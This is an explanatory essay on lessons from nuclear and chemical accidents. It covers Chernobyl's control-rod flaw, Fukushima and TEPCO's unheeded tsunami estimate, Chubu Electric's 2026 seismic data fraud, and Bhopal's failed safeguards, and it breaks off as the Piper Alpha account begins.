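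Six years later investigators were still unsure about the last few seconds. A group of Soviet experts ran three computer models, which gave power surges of 3.5 to 80 times the starting level, but none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, checked 13 possible explanations against the recorded data, and only the rod effect fitted. The IAEA's experts thought the rods had probably been decisive. They added that the exact trigger hardly mattered, since a failed pump or a burst tube could have set off much the same accident.

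### Deaths and contaminated land

Two workers died within hours. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, counts another 134 plant staff and emergency workers who developed acute radiation sickness, 28 of whom died within months. The clearest harm to the public is thyroid cancer in people who were young at the time, many of whom drank milk containing radioactive iodine. UNSCEAR reported in 2018 that nearly 20,000 people who were under 18 in 1986 had developed the disease by 2015 in Belarus, Ukraine and the four worst-affected regions of Russia. It attributed about a quarter of these cases to radiation.

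The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in 1986 and relocated about 220,000 more in later years. Radioactive caesium contaminated some 150,000 square kilometres of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Half of the remaining caesium decays every 30 years, so about 40 percent of the original amount was left by 2026.

Estimates of the eventual number of deaths differ enormously, mainly because most of the people exposed received small doses. Many forecasters assume that risk falls in proportion to dose and never reaches zero. If 5 million people each receive 10 millisieverts, about four years of natural background radiation, the conventional risk of 5 percent per sievert implies 2,500 cancer deaths (5,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05). Roughly a million of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the extra deaths.

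The total therefore depends on whether the assumption holds at low doses and on how many people the forecaster includes. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three governments, estimated up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues extended the calculation to all of Europe and estimated about 16,000 deaths by 2065. That year Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, writing for a Green member of the European Parliament, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide. UNSCEAR declines to give a figure for people with low doses because it considers the uncertainty unacceptable, which is scientifically defensible but doesn't mean that the number is zero.

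### Leningrad, 1975, and Ignalina, 1983

The first RBMK, at Leningrad, had an accident on 30 November 1975. Its operators had let the reactivity margin fall well below 15 rods, and a local surge in power destroyed a fuel tube and released radioactive material. The historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina call the accident a precursor to Chernobyl. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the tube. But a commission set up by the ministry that had designed the reactor called in 1976 for more work on the boiling effect, and the Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, which was not built until after Chernobyl.

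Nuclear Engineering International reports that the 15-rod limit entered the operating rules after the Leningrad accident. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants understood it as a way to keep power evenly spread across a very large core. They did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it, and nobody had told them what had caused the Leningrad accident.

The rod effect appeared in late 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. On 2 February 1984 the institute that had designed the reactor wrote to the directors of four plants, including Chernobyl. Its letter, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation, said that lowering a single manual rod from the top had added up to 0.01β of reactivity, and lowering the 24 emergency rods had added 0.03β. The letter was mostly reassuring, because it also said that dropping all the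 rods together had never raised the power, since the partly inserted rods outweighed the effect.

That was true of every trial up to then, but it depended on having dozens of rods partly inserted. In April 1986 the operators had raised nearly all of them. The Kurchatov Institute was more worried, and warned that a shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction. It thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations".

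The design institute proposed limiting the number of fully raised rods to 150 and redesigning the link between rod and graphite. Neither happened. According to the IAEA, many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Even the 150-rod limit might not have been enough. Chernobyl's fourth reactor had 211 rods, and with 150 fully raised and the other 61 only half a metre in, the reactivity margin would have been equivalent to just 3 to 5 rods.

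Efforts to economize had helped create the problem. A draft design from 1965 had absorbing sections 7 metres long, the full height of the core, but in the final design most were only 5 metres. The commission of inquiry found that the reactor broke nine articles of the Soviet Union's nuclear safety regulations, and that the designers had not declared any of these violations, although the regulations required them to. No independent body could make them do so. Until 1984 the committee that supervised reactor safety belonged to the ministry that designed the reactors.

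Chernobyl's director and the people who could have changed the design received the warning about the rods but did not act on it in time. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the warnings had never reached the plant.

### Blaming the operators

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, worked with the Soviet experts on the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for another, but it warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail. It did not know about the flaw in the rods, because the Soviet delegation had left it out of its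 account.

Some people in Moscow already had a better explanation. On 1 May, five days after the accident, the head of a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute told the institute's director that the design of the core and control rods had caused it. Experts at the Ministry of Power had reached a similar view by the end of the month. In June the same director chaired two meetings of a government council, where the council blamed the accident solely on staff errors.

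The flaw became public partly because foreign analysts found that boiling alone did not produce a surge like the one Soviet scientists had described in the official account. They looked for another mechanism and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), published in 1992, drew on two later Soviet inquiries to revise INSAG's earlier account, and it reassessed most of the supposed violations.

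| What INSAG-1 held against the operators | What INSAG-7 concluded |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade. | No such rule existed, though there should have been one. |
| They disconnected the emergency core cooling. | The chief engineer could authorise this, and did. It did not affect the accident. |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor. | Procedures required them to block it at low power, and that shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor sooner. |
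| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums. | They left one setting unchanged, but another level of protection still worked. |
| They left too few rods in the core. | They did, and it was far more dangerous than INSAG-1 had indicated. |

INSAG still faulted the operators, saying that when the power did not recover they "did not stop and think" but changed the test on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought that even the revised account was wrong in places. In Nuclear Engineering International he denied that the high water flow had caused boiling at the bottom of the core. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in the matter, but he had been making the same objection since 1987.

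Which of these accounts people accept affects what they do next. If undisciplined staff caused the accident, the remedy is to enforce the instructions, and countries with better-trained operators have little to learn. But obeying the instructions would not have made the reactor safe. The Soviet commission described how, without anyone breaking a rule, an automatic power reduction from full power could leave the reactor at 200 to 300 megawatts with a margin below 15 rods within about an hour. The rules then required an immediate shutdown, which could have caused the same accident.

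Soviet engineers did not rely on the official explanation themselves. Within about six weeks of the accident, they announced extra absorbers and a new limit on how far operators could raise the control rods. Outsiders, including reactor experts in other countries, had to learn from the official explanation, which left out the most important fact.

INSAG also coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report, for the habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats danger. The term covers failings that break no rule. For example, the operators had permission to disconnect the emergency cooling, but leaving it off for hours while the test was on hold was still careless. In 1992 INSAG extended its criticism of safety culture from the plant to the designers, builders and regulators. The term's weakness is that almost any organisation seems to have a poor safety culture after an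 accident.

### Changes to the remaining reactors

The modifications dealt with both dangerous properties. To weaken the boiling effect, engineers put 80 to 90 fixed absorbers in each core, used more highly enriched fuel, and raised the normal margin to 43–48 rods. These changes reduced the effect of losing the water from about 5β to about 1β. New control rods left no column of water at the bottom for the graphite to push out, and they could be fully inserted within 12 seconds instead of 18. Every reactor also got 24 fast emergency rods that act in less than 2.5 seconds. The control room now displayed the margin, operators needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection, and a new rule forbade steady operation below 700 megawatts.

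There is reasonable evidence that these changes worked. When Soviet experts reran their models of the accident with the modified reactor, it shut down quickly. Those models had not reproduced the accident properly, so the full-scale tests at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988 are stronger evidence. In those tests, the fast rods performed as designed. The RBMK still has no containment around the whole reactor, although engineers planned to enlarge the steam relief system to handle nine or ten burst tubes instead of two.

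Seven RBMKs were running in January 2026, all in Russia, according to *Russia Extends Leningrad-4 Nuclear Plant Operating Licence For Five Years* (Kraev, 2026). The five-year extension allows Leningrad-4 to run for up to 50 years in total. The World Nuclear Association expects the last RBMK to close by the mid-2030s (*Russia*).

### Conventions without penalties

The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By September 1986 governments had agreed two conventions through the IAEA. One obliges a country to notify others promptly of an accident that could spread radioactive material across borders. The other sets out how countries can request and offer help. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced later, lets countries report the severity of incidents consistently, as the Institution of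 Chemical Engineers (IChemE) explains. It runs from 1 to 7, with Three Mile Island rated 5 and Chernobyl 7.

These measures deal with the aftermath of an accident, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, is meant to prevent one. Its members report on the safety of their own plants at regular meetings, where other governments question them, but the convention has no penalties for a country that does badly.

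In 1989, the companies that run reactors set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modelled on INPO. One of its aims, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was to end the illusion that a plant could operate entirely within its own company or country. Blandford and May regard WANO as necessary but too weak. It has no real authority over its members, so it mainly shares information.

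Sharing information would have helped with the first of the two precursors, since the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had happened at Leningrad. It would have helped much less with the second. The letter of February 1984 gave the right people the essential information, but nobody had the power to make them change the rods. Companies may be franker with a voluntary body because it cannot punish them. But without INPO's financial leverage, WANO can do little about a company that receives a warning and decides to delay acting on it.

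## Fukushima, 2011

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) also received a warning and put off acting on it. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside electricity to its Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's north-east coast, and a tsunami about three times as high as the sea wall then flooded the backup generators. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of that height was possible, and a French plant had lost some of the same kinds of equipment in a flood in 1999.

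### How three reactors lost their cooling

Fukushima Daiichi had six boiling water reactors, in which the cooling water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine directly. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 were running when the magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck. They shut down automatically, as did eight others along the coast (Burns, 2012, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*). Because the plant had lost its connection to the grid, diesel generators started to power the pumps that carried away the decay heat.

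The tsunami arrived less than an hour later. Its highest wave was about 15 metres, while the sea wall was 5.1 metres high, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The buildings of the first four reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea. Water poured into their basements, which held generators, backup batteries and the equipment that distributed electricity. Only one generator on the site still worked. The plant had plenty of backups, but one flood could reach nearly all of them. Analysts normally considered earthquakes and floods separately, although a large undersea earthquake can cause both.

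Reactor 1 lost adequate cooling within hours, reactor 3 within 36 hours and reactor 2 within 71. Workers pumped in seawater with portable equipment, but only after delays that Blandford and May attribute partly to poor communication and unclear responsibilities. Some decisions needed approval from people far from the plant, and a few from the prime minister.

As at Three Mile Island, the overheated fuel rods produced hydrogen. Nitrogen in the containments kept the hydrogen from burning there, but it leaked into the surrounding buildings, and the buildings of reactors 1 and 3 exploded. Hydrogen from reactor 3 also flowed into reactor 4's building, which exploded too, although reactor 4 had no fuel in its core. The blasts damaged equipment and made it harder to work on the neighbouring reactors. Reactors 5 and 6 stood apart on higher ground, and the one surviving generator helped save both.

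Like Chernobyl, the accident received the top rating of 7, though it released far less radioactive material. In 2012 Blandford and May estimated that about 250 square miles were contaminated above safety levels.

### Deaths from the evacuation

The government first told people within three kilometres of the plant to leave, then extended the evacuation to as far as thirty. The International House of Japan (2026) puts the peak number of evacuees at 160,000.

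The evacuation did much more harm to residents' health than the radiation did. UNSCEAR has found no ill health among them that it can attribute to radiation. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture had counted about 2,300 "disaster-related deaths" by 2020, from causes such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and suicide. The count excludes people killed directly by the earthquake and tsunami. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from an inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament, records at least 60 deaths by the end of March 2011 among patients moved from nearby hospitals and care homes.

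Some of the 2,300 had lost their homes to the tsunami and might have died even without the nuclear accident. But the tsunami killed far more people in the nearby prefectures of Miyagi and Iwate, where officials counted only about 900 and 500 disaster-related deaths. This suggests that the nuclear evacuation accounts for much of Fukushima's total, though nobody can give an exact share.

The evacuation, a precaution meant to protect people, caused these deaths. That doesn't mean everyone should have stayed, because officials had to decide before they knew how much radioactive material would escape. At one point the government was considering evacuating Tokyo. But while a healthy family can drive away at little risk, a bedridden patient may not survive a long bus journey to a gymnasium with no doctor. Such patients could have sheltered indoors until staff had arranged transport and care.

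As a second precaution, Japan closed its other reactors. Nuclear power's share of the country's electricity fell from about 30 percent to zero within 14 months of the accident. Blandford and May give death rates per terawatt-hour of electricity of 0.04 for nuclear power, 4 for gas and 161 for coal. At those rates, replacing 100 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity with gas would cause about 400 more deaths. The figures are crude (the American rate for coal is 15, not 161), so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

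### What TEPCO knew before 2011

The parliamentary commission concluded that the causes of the accident had been foreseeable. Geologists had found that a great tsunami in 869 carried sand far inland on the plain north of the plant. In 2002 a government panel warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off that coast, including the stretch opposite Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied the panel's assumptions to the plant and calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the matter further and left the defences as they were. TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

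The managers had a case for waiting. Nobody had a record of such an earthquake directly off Fukushima, and experts disagreed about the panel's warning. Japanese courts acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. But a risk can be too uncertain to support a conviction and still justify spending money on precautions. Watertight doors, or a few generators higher up the hill, would have cost TEPCO much less than a 16-metre wall. At reactors 5 and 6, one working generator made a large difference.

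The Japanese government admitted a more general mistake in its report to the IAEA three months after the accident. Designers had relied on folklore and the traces of past tsunamis, and had not thought enough about how often very large earthquakes recur. An event that happens once in a thousand years can easily be missing from a few centuries of records.

### The flood at Le Blayais

The Le Blayais plant has four reactors beside the Gironde estuary in south-western France. Its sea walls were between 4.75 and 5.2 metres high. In November 1999 the plant's annual safety report included a plan to raise them to 5.7 metres the following year, but the owner, EDF, delayed the work.

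On the night of 27 December a storm drove waves over the walls at high tide. The flood knocked out most of the plant's power supplies, and diesel generators took over. At reactor 1 the water also disabled one of the two sets of pumps in an essential cooling-water system, and losing the other set would have endangered the plant. Part of the emergency core cooling failed at reactors 1 and 2. Enough pumps and generators kept working to keep the reactors cool, and nobody was hurt.

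EDF and several advisory committees then spent seven years reviewing the flood, focusing on combinations of events such as a storm, a high tide and heavy rain. Most French plants at risk of flooding got higher walls, better-sealed doors and stricter procedures for acting on a flood warning, at a total cost of about €110 million. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly a thousand times as much.

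Trial and error had worked in France without harming anyone. But the flood had little visible effect in Japan, even though Japanese companies belonged to WANO. Blandford and May think TEPCO could have used at least two of the French lessons, which were to protect backup power and to rehearse what to do in a flood. Japan's regulator had also warned TEPCO about its backup power.

Cost may help to explain why the lesson of Le Blayais did not spread abroad. Blandford and May reviewed the industry's accidents and near misses and found that companies were more likely to adopt measures that also made plants run more efficiently, such as standard procedures, than to pay upfront for protection against a disaster that might never come. A sea wall does not make a plant more efficient. The incident was also easy for foreigners to overlook because it was rated only 2 on the international scale.

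Floods also leave little room for gradual learning, because a slightly higher flood can do vastly more damage. A wall may prevent any harm until the water rises just above it, when it may reach every generator in the basement. In June 2011 the Missouri River rose to nearly 1,007 feet above sea level around the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, which had protection up to 1,009 feet. The NRC had ordered an increase to 1,014 feet, and the plant's operator had contested the order for a time.

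An event that is unlikely at one plant may be likely somewhere in the world. Suppose each of 200 sites has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a flood worse than its plant can withstand, independent of other sites and years. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.9999^8,000, or about 55 percent.

### A regulator that depended on the industry

Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and blamed it on "collusion between the government, the regulators, and TEPCO". It described the relationship as regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the companies it was supposed to supervise. That would explain why the regulator warned TEPCO about its backup power but didn't make it act.

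After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC told American plants to prepare for fires and explosions that might destroy large parts of a site. Plants had to have ways of cooling the fuel when the normal equipment and power were gone. One of the commission's examples was that Japan's regulator knew about these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

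Nishida (2022), in *What Nuclear Safety Lessons Have Been Learned Since the Fukushima Disaster?*, argues that a regulator needs independence from the companies, from politicians and from the parts of government that promote nuclear power. Moving the regulator out of the ministry directly addresses only the last of these. A legally separate regulator can still depend on the companies for expertise and information.

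In the English summary, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and attributed it to habits such as reflexive obedience. He meant this as self-criticism, but it also gave people in other countries a reason to think their own plants were safe.

### Ways of dismissing another country's accident

Blandford and May describe three common responses to a nuclear accident abroad: "we don't build our reactors that way", "we don't operate them that way", and "we understand the governing phenomenology" (the physical processes involved). These responses are sometimes correct, as with Chernobyl's control rods, but they are also convenient. Some Americans wrongly dismissed foreign experience before the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

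Blandford and May think none of the three works well for Fukushima. Other countries, including the United States, have reactors of the same design, and Japanese companies did not run theirs in a fundamentally different way. Engineers understood what happens inside an overheated reactor, but nobody understands earthquakes and tsunamis well enough to predict them precisely.

Experts nevertheless argued that the accident should not count against their assurances, and Downer (2014), in *Disowning Fukushima*, sorts their arguments into four defences. The first was that the safety assessment had not failed, because the tsunami was larger than anything the plant was meant to withstand. The second was that the assessment had failed, but that this did not cast doubt on assessments of other plants. The third was that the calculations would have been right if people had followed the rules. The fourth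 was that the calculations had been wrong, but that experts had since corrected them.

Downer thinks it is sometimes reasonable to explain away awkward evidence. If an amateur finds that water boils at 98 degrees, the thermometer is probably faulty. But this becomes a problem when every accident gets its own explanation, because then Windscale (a British reactor fire in 1957), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are all exceptions and none of them reduces confidence in the method. The same authorities had been saying for decades that Japanese reactors were safe.

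Airlines and governments expect occasional aircraft crashes and plan for them, but Downer argues that governments treat meltdowns as too unlikely to need serious planning. At Fukushima, the staff had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the gauges. Their radiation meters could not display levels as high as a severe accident might produce. According to a former safety manager, the emergency plans did not mention cooling the core with seawater. American plants had guidelines for severe accidents, but training in them was voluntary, and an audit after Fukushima found that many plants had neglected them.

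Downer's argument is strongest against precise claims about how rare meltdowns are. It is weaker against the claim that the industry learns, because the fourth defence is sometimes true. French plants, for example, were better protected from floods after 2000. One way to tell a good explanation from an excuse is to ask whether the people offering it had identified the weakness before the accident. If they had considered the Japanese plant safe until the day of the tsunami, their confidence in other plants deserves less trust.

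### What governments changed

In September 2012 Japan set up a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), outside the industry ministry. Stricter standards followed in July 2013, and existing reactors had to meet them before they could restart. Five years later nine reactors had done so. Germany returned to a plan to close its reactors early, and Italy gave up its plans for new ones.

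The European Union ran "stress tests" in 2011 and 2012. Operators worked out how their plants would cope with extreme earthquakes and floods and with a long loss of power or cooling. National regulators checked the results, and experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports. They found improvements to make at nearly every plant, and the European Commission estimated the total cost at €10–25 billion. Foreign reviewers were valuable because they had less reason to accept a country's usual assumptions about its own plants. But they could only recommend changes, and each government decided what to require.

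Governments mostly relied on the international agreements they already had. Burns, a former general counsel of the NRC, considers this pragmatic because the accident revealed too little vigilance in applying accepted safety principles rather than a gap in the principles themselves.

In the United States, an NRC task force made twelve recommendations after a ninety-day review. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment that could cool the fuel if the installed systems failed. It also required better instruments for the pools that hold used fuel, and reliable vents for reactors with containments like those at Fukushima. The industry keeps more portable equipment at depots in Memphis and Phoenix. This approach does not require anyone to predict which disaster will disable the plant, but workers must still be able to move and connect the equipment,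 perhaps on a site covered in debris. No American plant has yet needed the equipment to prevent a meltdown, so the evidence that it would work comes mainly from drills and inspections.

The NRC rejected several other proposals because of their cost. Under its "backfit" rule, the agency can generally require a change at existing plants only if the change is necessary for adequate protection, or if it would increase safety substantially and by enough to justify the expense. NRC staff wanted filters on the vents to hold back radioactive particles if operators had to release pressure from a damaged reactor, but the commissioners declined to require them. They also declined to make plants move used fuel out of the pools sooner. In 2019 they voted 3–2 to drop from a new rule a general requirement that plants protect their emergency equipment against floods and earthquakes as severe as updated estimates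 predicted, leaving the agency to deal with those hazards plant by plant.

A cost test is reasonable in principle, because money spent on a useless filter cannot be spent on something better. But the result depends heavily on the estimated chance of an accident. In a hypothetical example, a filter costs $15 million, would prevent $10 billion of damage in a meltdown, and will serve a reactor for 25 years. If the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected benefit is $10 billion × 25 ÷ 100,000, or $2.5 million, and the filter fails the test. If the true chance is ten times higher, the benefit is $25 million and the filter passes. Anyone who shares Downer's doubts about such probabilities should therefore doubt some of these refusals too.

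### Restarts and falsified data in 2026

By September 2026, 15 Japanese reactors had restarted since the accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reported that 11 were running at that point and that more than 20 of the original 54 were being dismantled. TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor resumed commercial operation in April, the company's first since 2011 (Nuclear News' *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response*, 2026). The reactor had passed the NRA's safety review in 2017, but the NRA then kept it shut because of flaws in the plant's protection against terrorism. Reactor 7 will restart more than a year late because TEPCO has not finished a required anti-terrorism facility, as Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa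 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reported in November.

These delays suggest that the new regulator is willing to keep a powerful company waiting. The Hamaoka plant, on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, is a less reassuring case. It stands in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and its reactors have been shut since 2011. Its owner, Chubu Electric, built a 22-metre sea wall and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of the reactors. On 5 January 2026 the company admitted to problems with the earthquake data in those applications. Two days later the NRA's chairman called this "a fabrication of screening data", according to Jiji Press's *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026).

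The data concerned the strongest shaking that the reactors would have to withstand. Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average as representative. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains that its staff instead chose a wave they liked and then picked 19 others to make it look average. Suppose the simulated waves average 1,000 units of strength and the company would prefer 800. It can choose a wave of 800 and add 19 others that also average about 800. The regulator then sees 20 waves that average about 800, with no sign of the stronger ones left out. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a contractor selected from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases nearly 30,000.

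An outside committee of lawyers reported in September that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices. The falsification had begun by about 2012, just after Fukushima. Senior managers had pressed staff over delays in getting permission to restart, so the stricter review had created pressure to cheat. Senior managers dismissed concerns that employees raised in 2019 and 2021.

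The NRA was more independent than its predecessor, but it still relied on data from Chubu, the company it was judging, and in 2023 it broadly accepted Chubu's figure for the maximum shaking. It learned of the fraud only from an outside tip-off in February 2025. After the NRA began asking questions, Chubu collected or rewrote data for 69 of the 225 assessments. To catch this kind of fraud itself, a regulator would need to obtain the full set of simulations or run some of its own.

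The reactors were shut down throughout, so the discovery came before any earthquake could test the false figures. Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its applications, though it intends to reapply. On 26 November it submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and announced action against seven former executives. It asked one of them, a former president, to return half of six months' pay, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

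## Bhopal, Piper Alpha and the process industries

The deadliest industrial accident in history happened at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, in central India, where more than 40 tons of poisonous gas escaped on the night of 2 December 1984. In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Engineers call chemical works, refineries and oil platforms the process industries. These industries have far more accidents than nuclear power, and so more experience to learn from, but that experience is harder to spread because they have thousands of sites run by companies of every size.

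### The gas release at Bhopal

The Bhopal factory belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company with a similar plant at Institute, West Virginia. The Bhopal factory made pesticides from methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off a vapour heavier than air. The liquid also reacts with water and produces heat, so operators are supposed to keep it at or below 0°C to slow the reaction and give them time to act.

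Water got into one of the storage tanks. At 11 p.m. an operator noticed that the pressure was higher than usual but still within the working range, according to HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*. After midnight the pressure rose fast, and the operator went to the tank and heard it rumbling. Then the safety valve opened. None of the plant's five defences against such a release was adequate that night.

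| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Slow any reaction in the tank | Off for months |
| High-temperature alarm | Warn the operators | Disconnected along with the refrigeration |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping vapour | Not in service |
| Flare tower | Burn the remaining vapour | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |
| Water curtain | Absorb gas in the open air | Too low to reach the plume |

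Accounts differ on the scrubber. A review of Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law attributes its failure to gas pressure beyond its design limits. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes the scrubber as inactive, but notes that the liquid inside was warm the next morning, so it may have treated some of the gas.

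Investigators also disagree about how the water got in. IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* notes that workers routinely flushed the vent pipes with water to clear deposits, and Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) points to a leaking valve. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, raises the possibility of sabotage, which is Union Carbide's explanation. Sabotage would affect who was guilty, but it would not explain why the refrigeration was off.

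Estimates of the Bhopal death toll vary widely. The National Research Council gives about 3,800 immediate deaths. Indian compensation figures include 5,295 deaths, while Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 in the following years. Nobody had a full register of the people in the shanty town beside the plant, families buried or cremated many of the dead in haste, and doctors cannot easily tell which later deaths from lung disease the gas caused.

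### Leaks and an audit before 1984

In December 1981 a leak of phosgene, another poisonous gas used at the plant, killed a maintenance worker. More leaks in 1982 injured other workers. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, began publishing articles that year warning that the factory could destroy the city.

In May 1982 a team of American engineers from Union Carbide inspected the plant. They saw no imminent danger but listed serious concerns, including possible toxic releases from the phosgene and methyl isocyanate units. Local managers later reported that they had dealt with nearly all the problems. Even if they had, this gave little protection, because an audit covers only a plant's condition at the time of the visit. The refrigeration was still running in 1982, but managers switched it off in 1984. The plant was losing money and cutting staff, and the cuts weakened several safeguards at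 once, much as one flood disabled most of the generators at Fukushima.

A more exact warning came less than three months before the disaster, from Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia. *Rethinking Bhopal*, an analysis on a campaign group's website, centres on a company safety survey dated 11 September 1984. The survey warned that leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in the Institute plant's methyl isocyanate tanks. Union Carbide did not pass it on to Bhopal, although the Indian plant had a similar design.

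### New laws in America and Europe

Union Carbide stopped making methyl isocyanate at Institute after the disaster. In August 1985, soon after production resumed, a different pesticide chemical leaked there and sent about 100 people to hospital. After that, Americans could hardly regard accidents like Bhopal as a problem only for poor countries. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell local officials and fire departments which hazardous chemicals they hold and to report significant releases.

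Disclosure helps firefighters, but separate rules govern how companies run their plants. In 1990 Congress ordered the workplace safety agency, OSHA, to write rules for managing dangerous processes. Its 1992 standard has 14 elements. Companies must analyse hazards, maintain critical equipment and review any change before making it. They must also begin investigating a near miss within 48 hours if it could reasonably have become a catastrophic release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also requires companies to write risk management plans and update them every five years.

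The same law created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent agency that started work in 1998. It investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone or write rules. OSHA and the EPA mainly look for violations, while the CSB also looks for causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue or postponed maintenance, and it can criticise the regulators.

Europe had acted earlier because its accidents came earlier. In 1974 a temporary pipe failed at Flixborough in England, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people. Two years later a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin. The cloud killed nobody directly, but it gave about 200 people, mostly children, a severe skin disease and forced hundreds from their homes. The European Community adopted the Seveso directive in 1982 and tightened it after Bhopal.

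The directive's requirements depend on how much of a dangerous substance a site holds. The threshold for methyl isocyanate became 150 kilograms, and the Bhopal release was more than 200 times that. Sites with the largest quantities must give the authorities a safety report. Later versions of the directive also require governments to consider the distance between hazardous plants and housing. American companies, by contrast, audit their own compliance with the OSHA standard every three years and do not need a regulator to accept their hazard analysis.

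The chemical industry also tried to regulate itself, through a programme called Responsible Care. The programme lacked the financial leverage of INPO, the American nuclear operators' body. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the pollution records of American companies and found that members were improving more slowly than non-members. Toxic emissions are an imperfect guide to the risk of a disaster, but the result does not support the idea that membership alone made companies more careful.

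### Keeping less of the dangerous substance

On the night of the accident, the Bhopal plant was storing more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a chemical it needed only as a step in making its products and was not producing at the time. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who had been a safety adviser at the company ICI, had already argued after Flixborough, with the slogan "What you don't have, can't leak," that engineers should ask whether they need such stocks before designing protection for them.

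Engineers call this approach inherently safer design. They can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a less dangerous one, use it at a lower temperature or pressure, or simplify the plant so there are fewer ways to make a mistake. Safeguards such as scrubbers leave the hazard in place and have to work when something goes wrong, whereas keeping a smaller stock limits the harm even if they all fail.

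Plants could use methyl isocyanate without storing it. In 1985 DuPont began making the chemical at La Porte, Texas, and using it as it was produced. The Institute plant kept a stock for much longer. In 2008, when Bayer owned it, an explosion there killed two workers and threw debris against the shield around a methyl isocyanate tank. The tank survived, and Bayer gave up the chemical in 2011.

However, inherently safer design deals with one hazard at a time, and it can move risk elsewhere. In 2014 a leak of a different toxic chemical killed four workers at La Porte. A factory that halves its stock may need twice as many deliveries by road. Refrigerator makers once replaced toxic ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safe in a kitchen but turned out to damage the ozone layer. Someone still has to compare the total risk before and after a change.

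### The fire on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha sent oil and gas ashore and was connected by pipeline to neighbouring platforms. On 6 July 1988 workers took out of service one of its two pumps for condensate, a light and very flammable liquid. Contractors removed the pump's safety valve to check it. They could not put it back before the evening, so they closed the open pipe with a metal plate that was not leak-tight.

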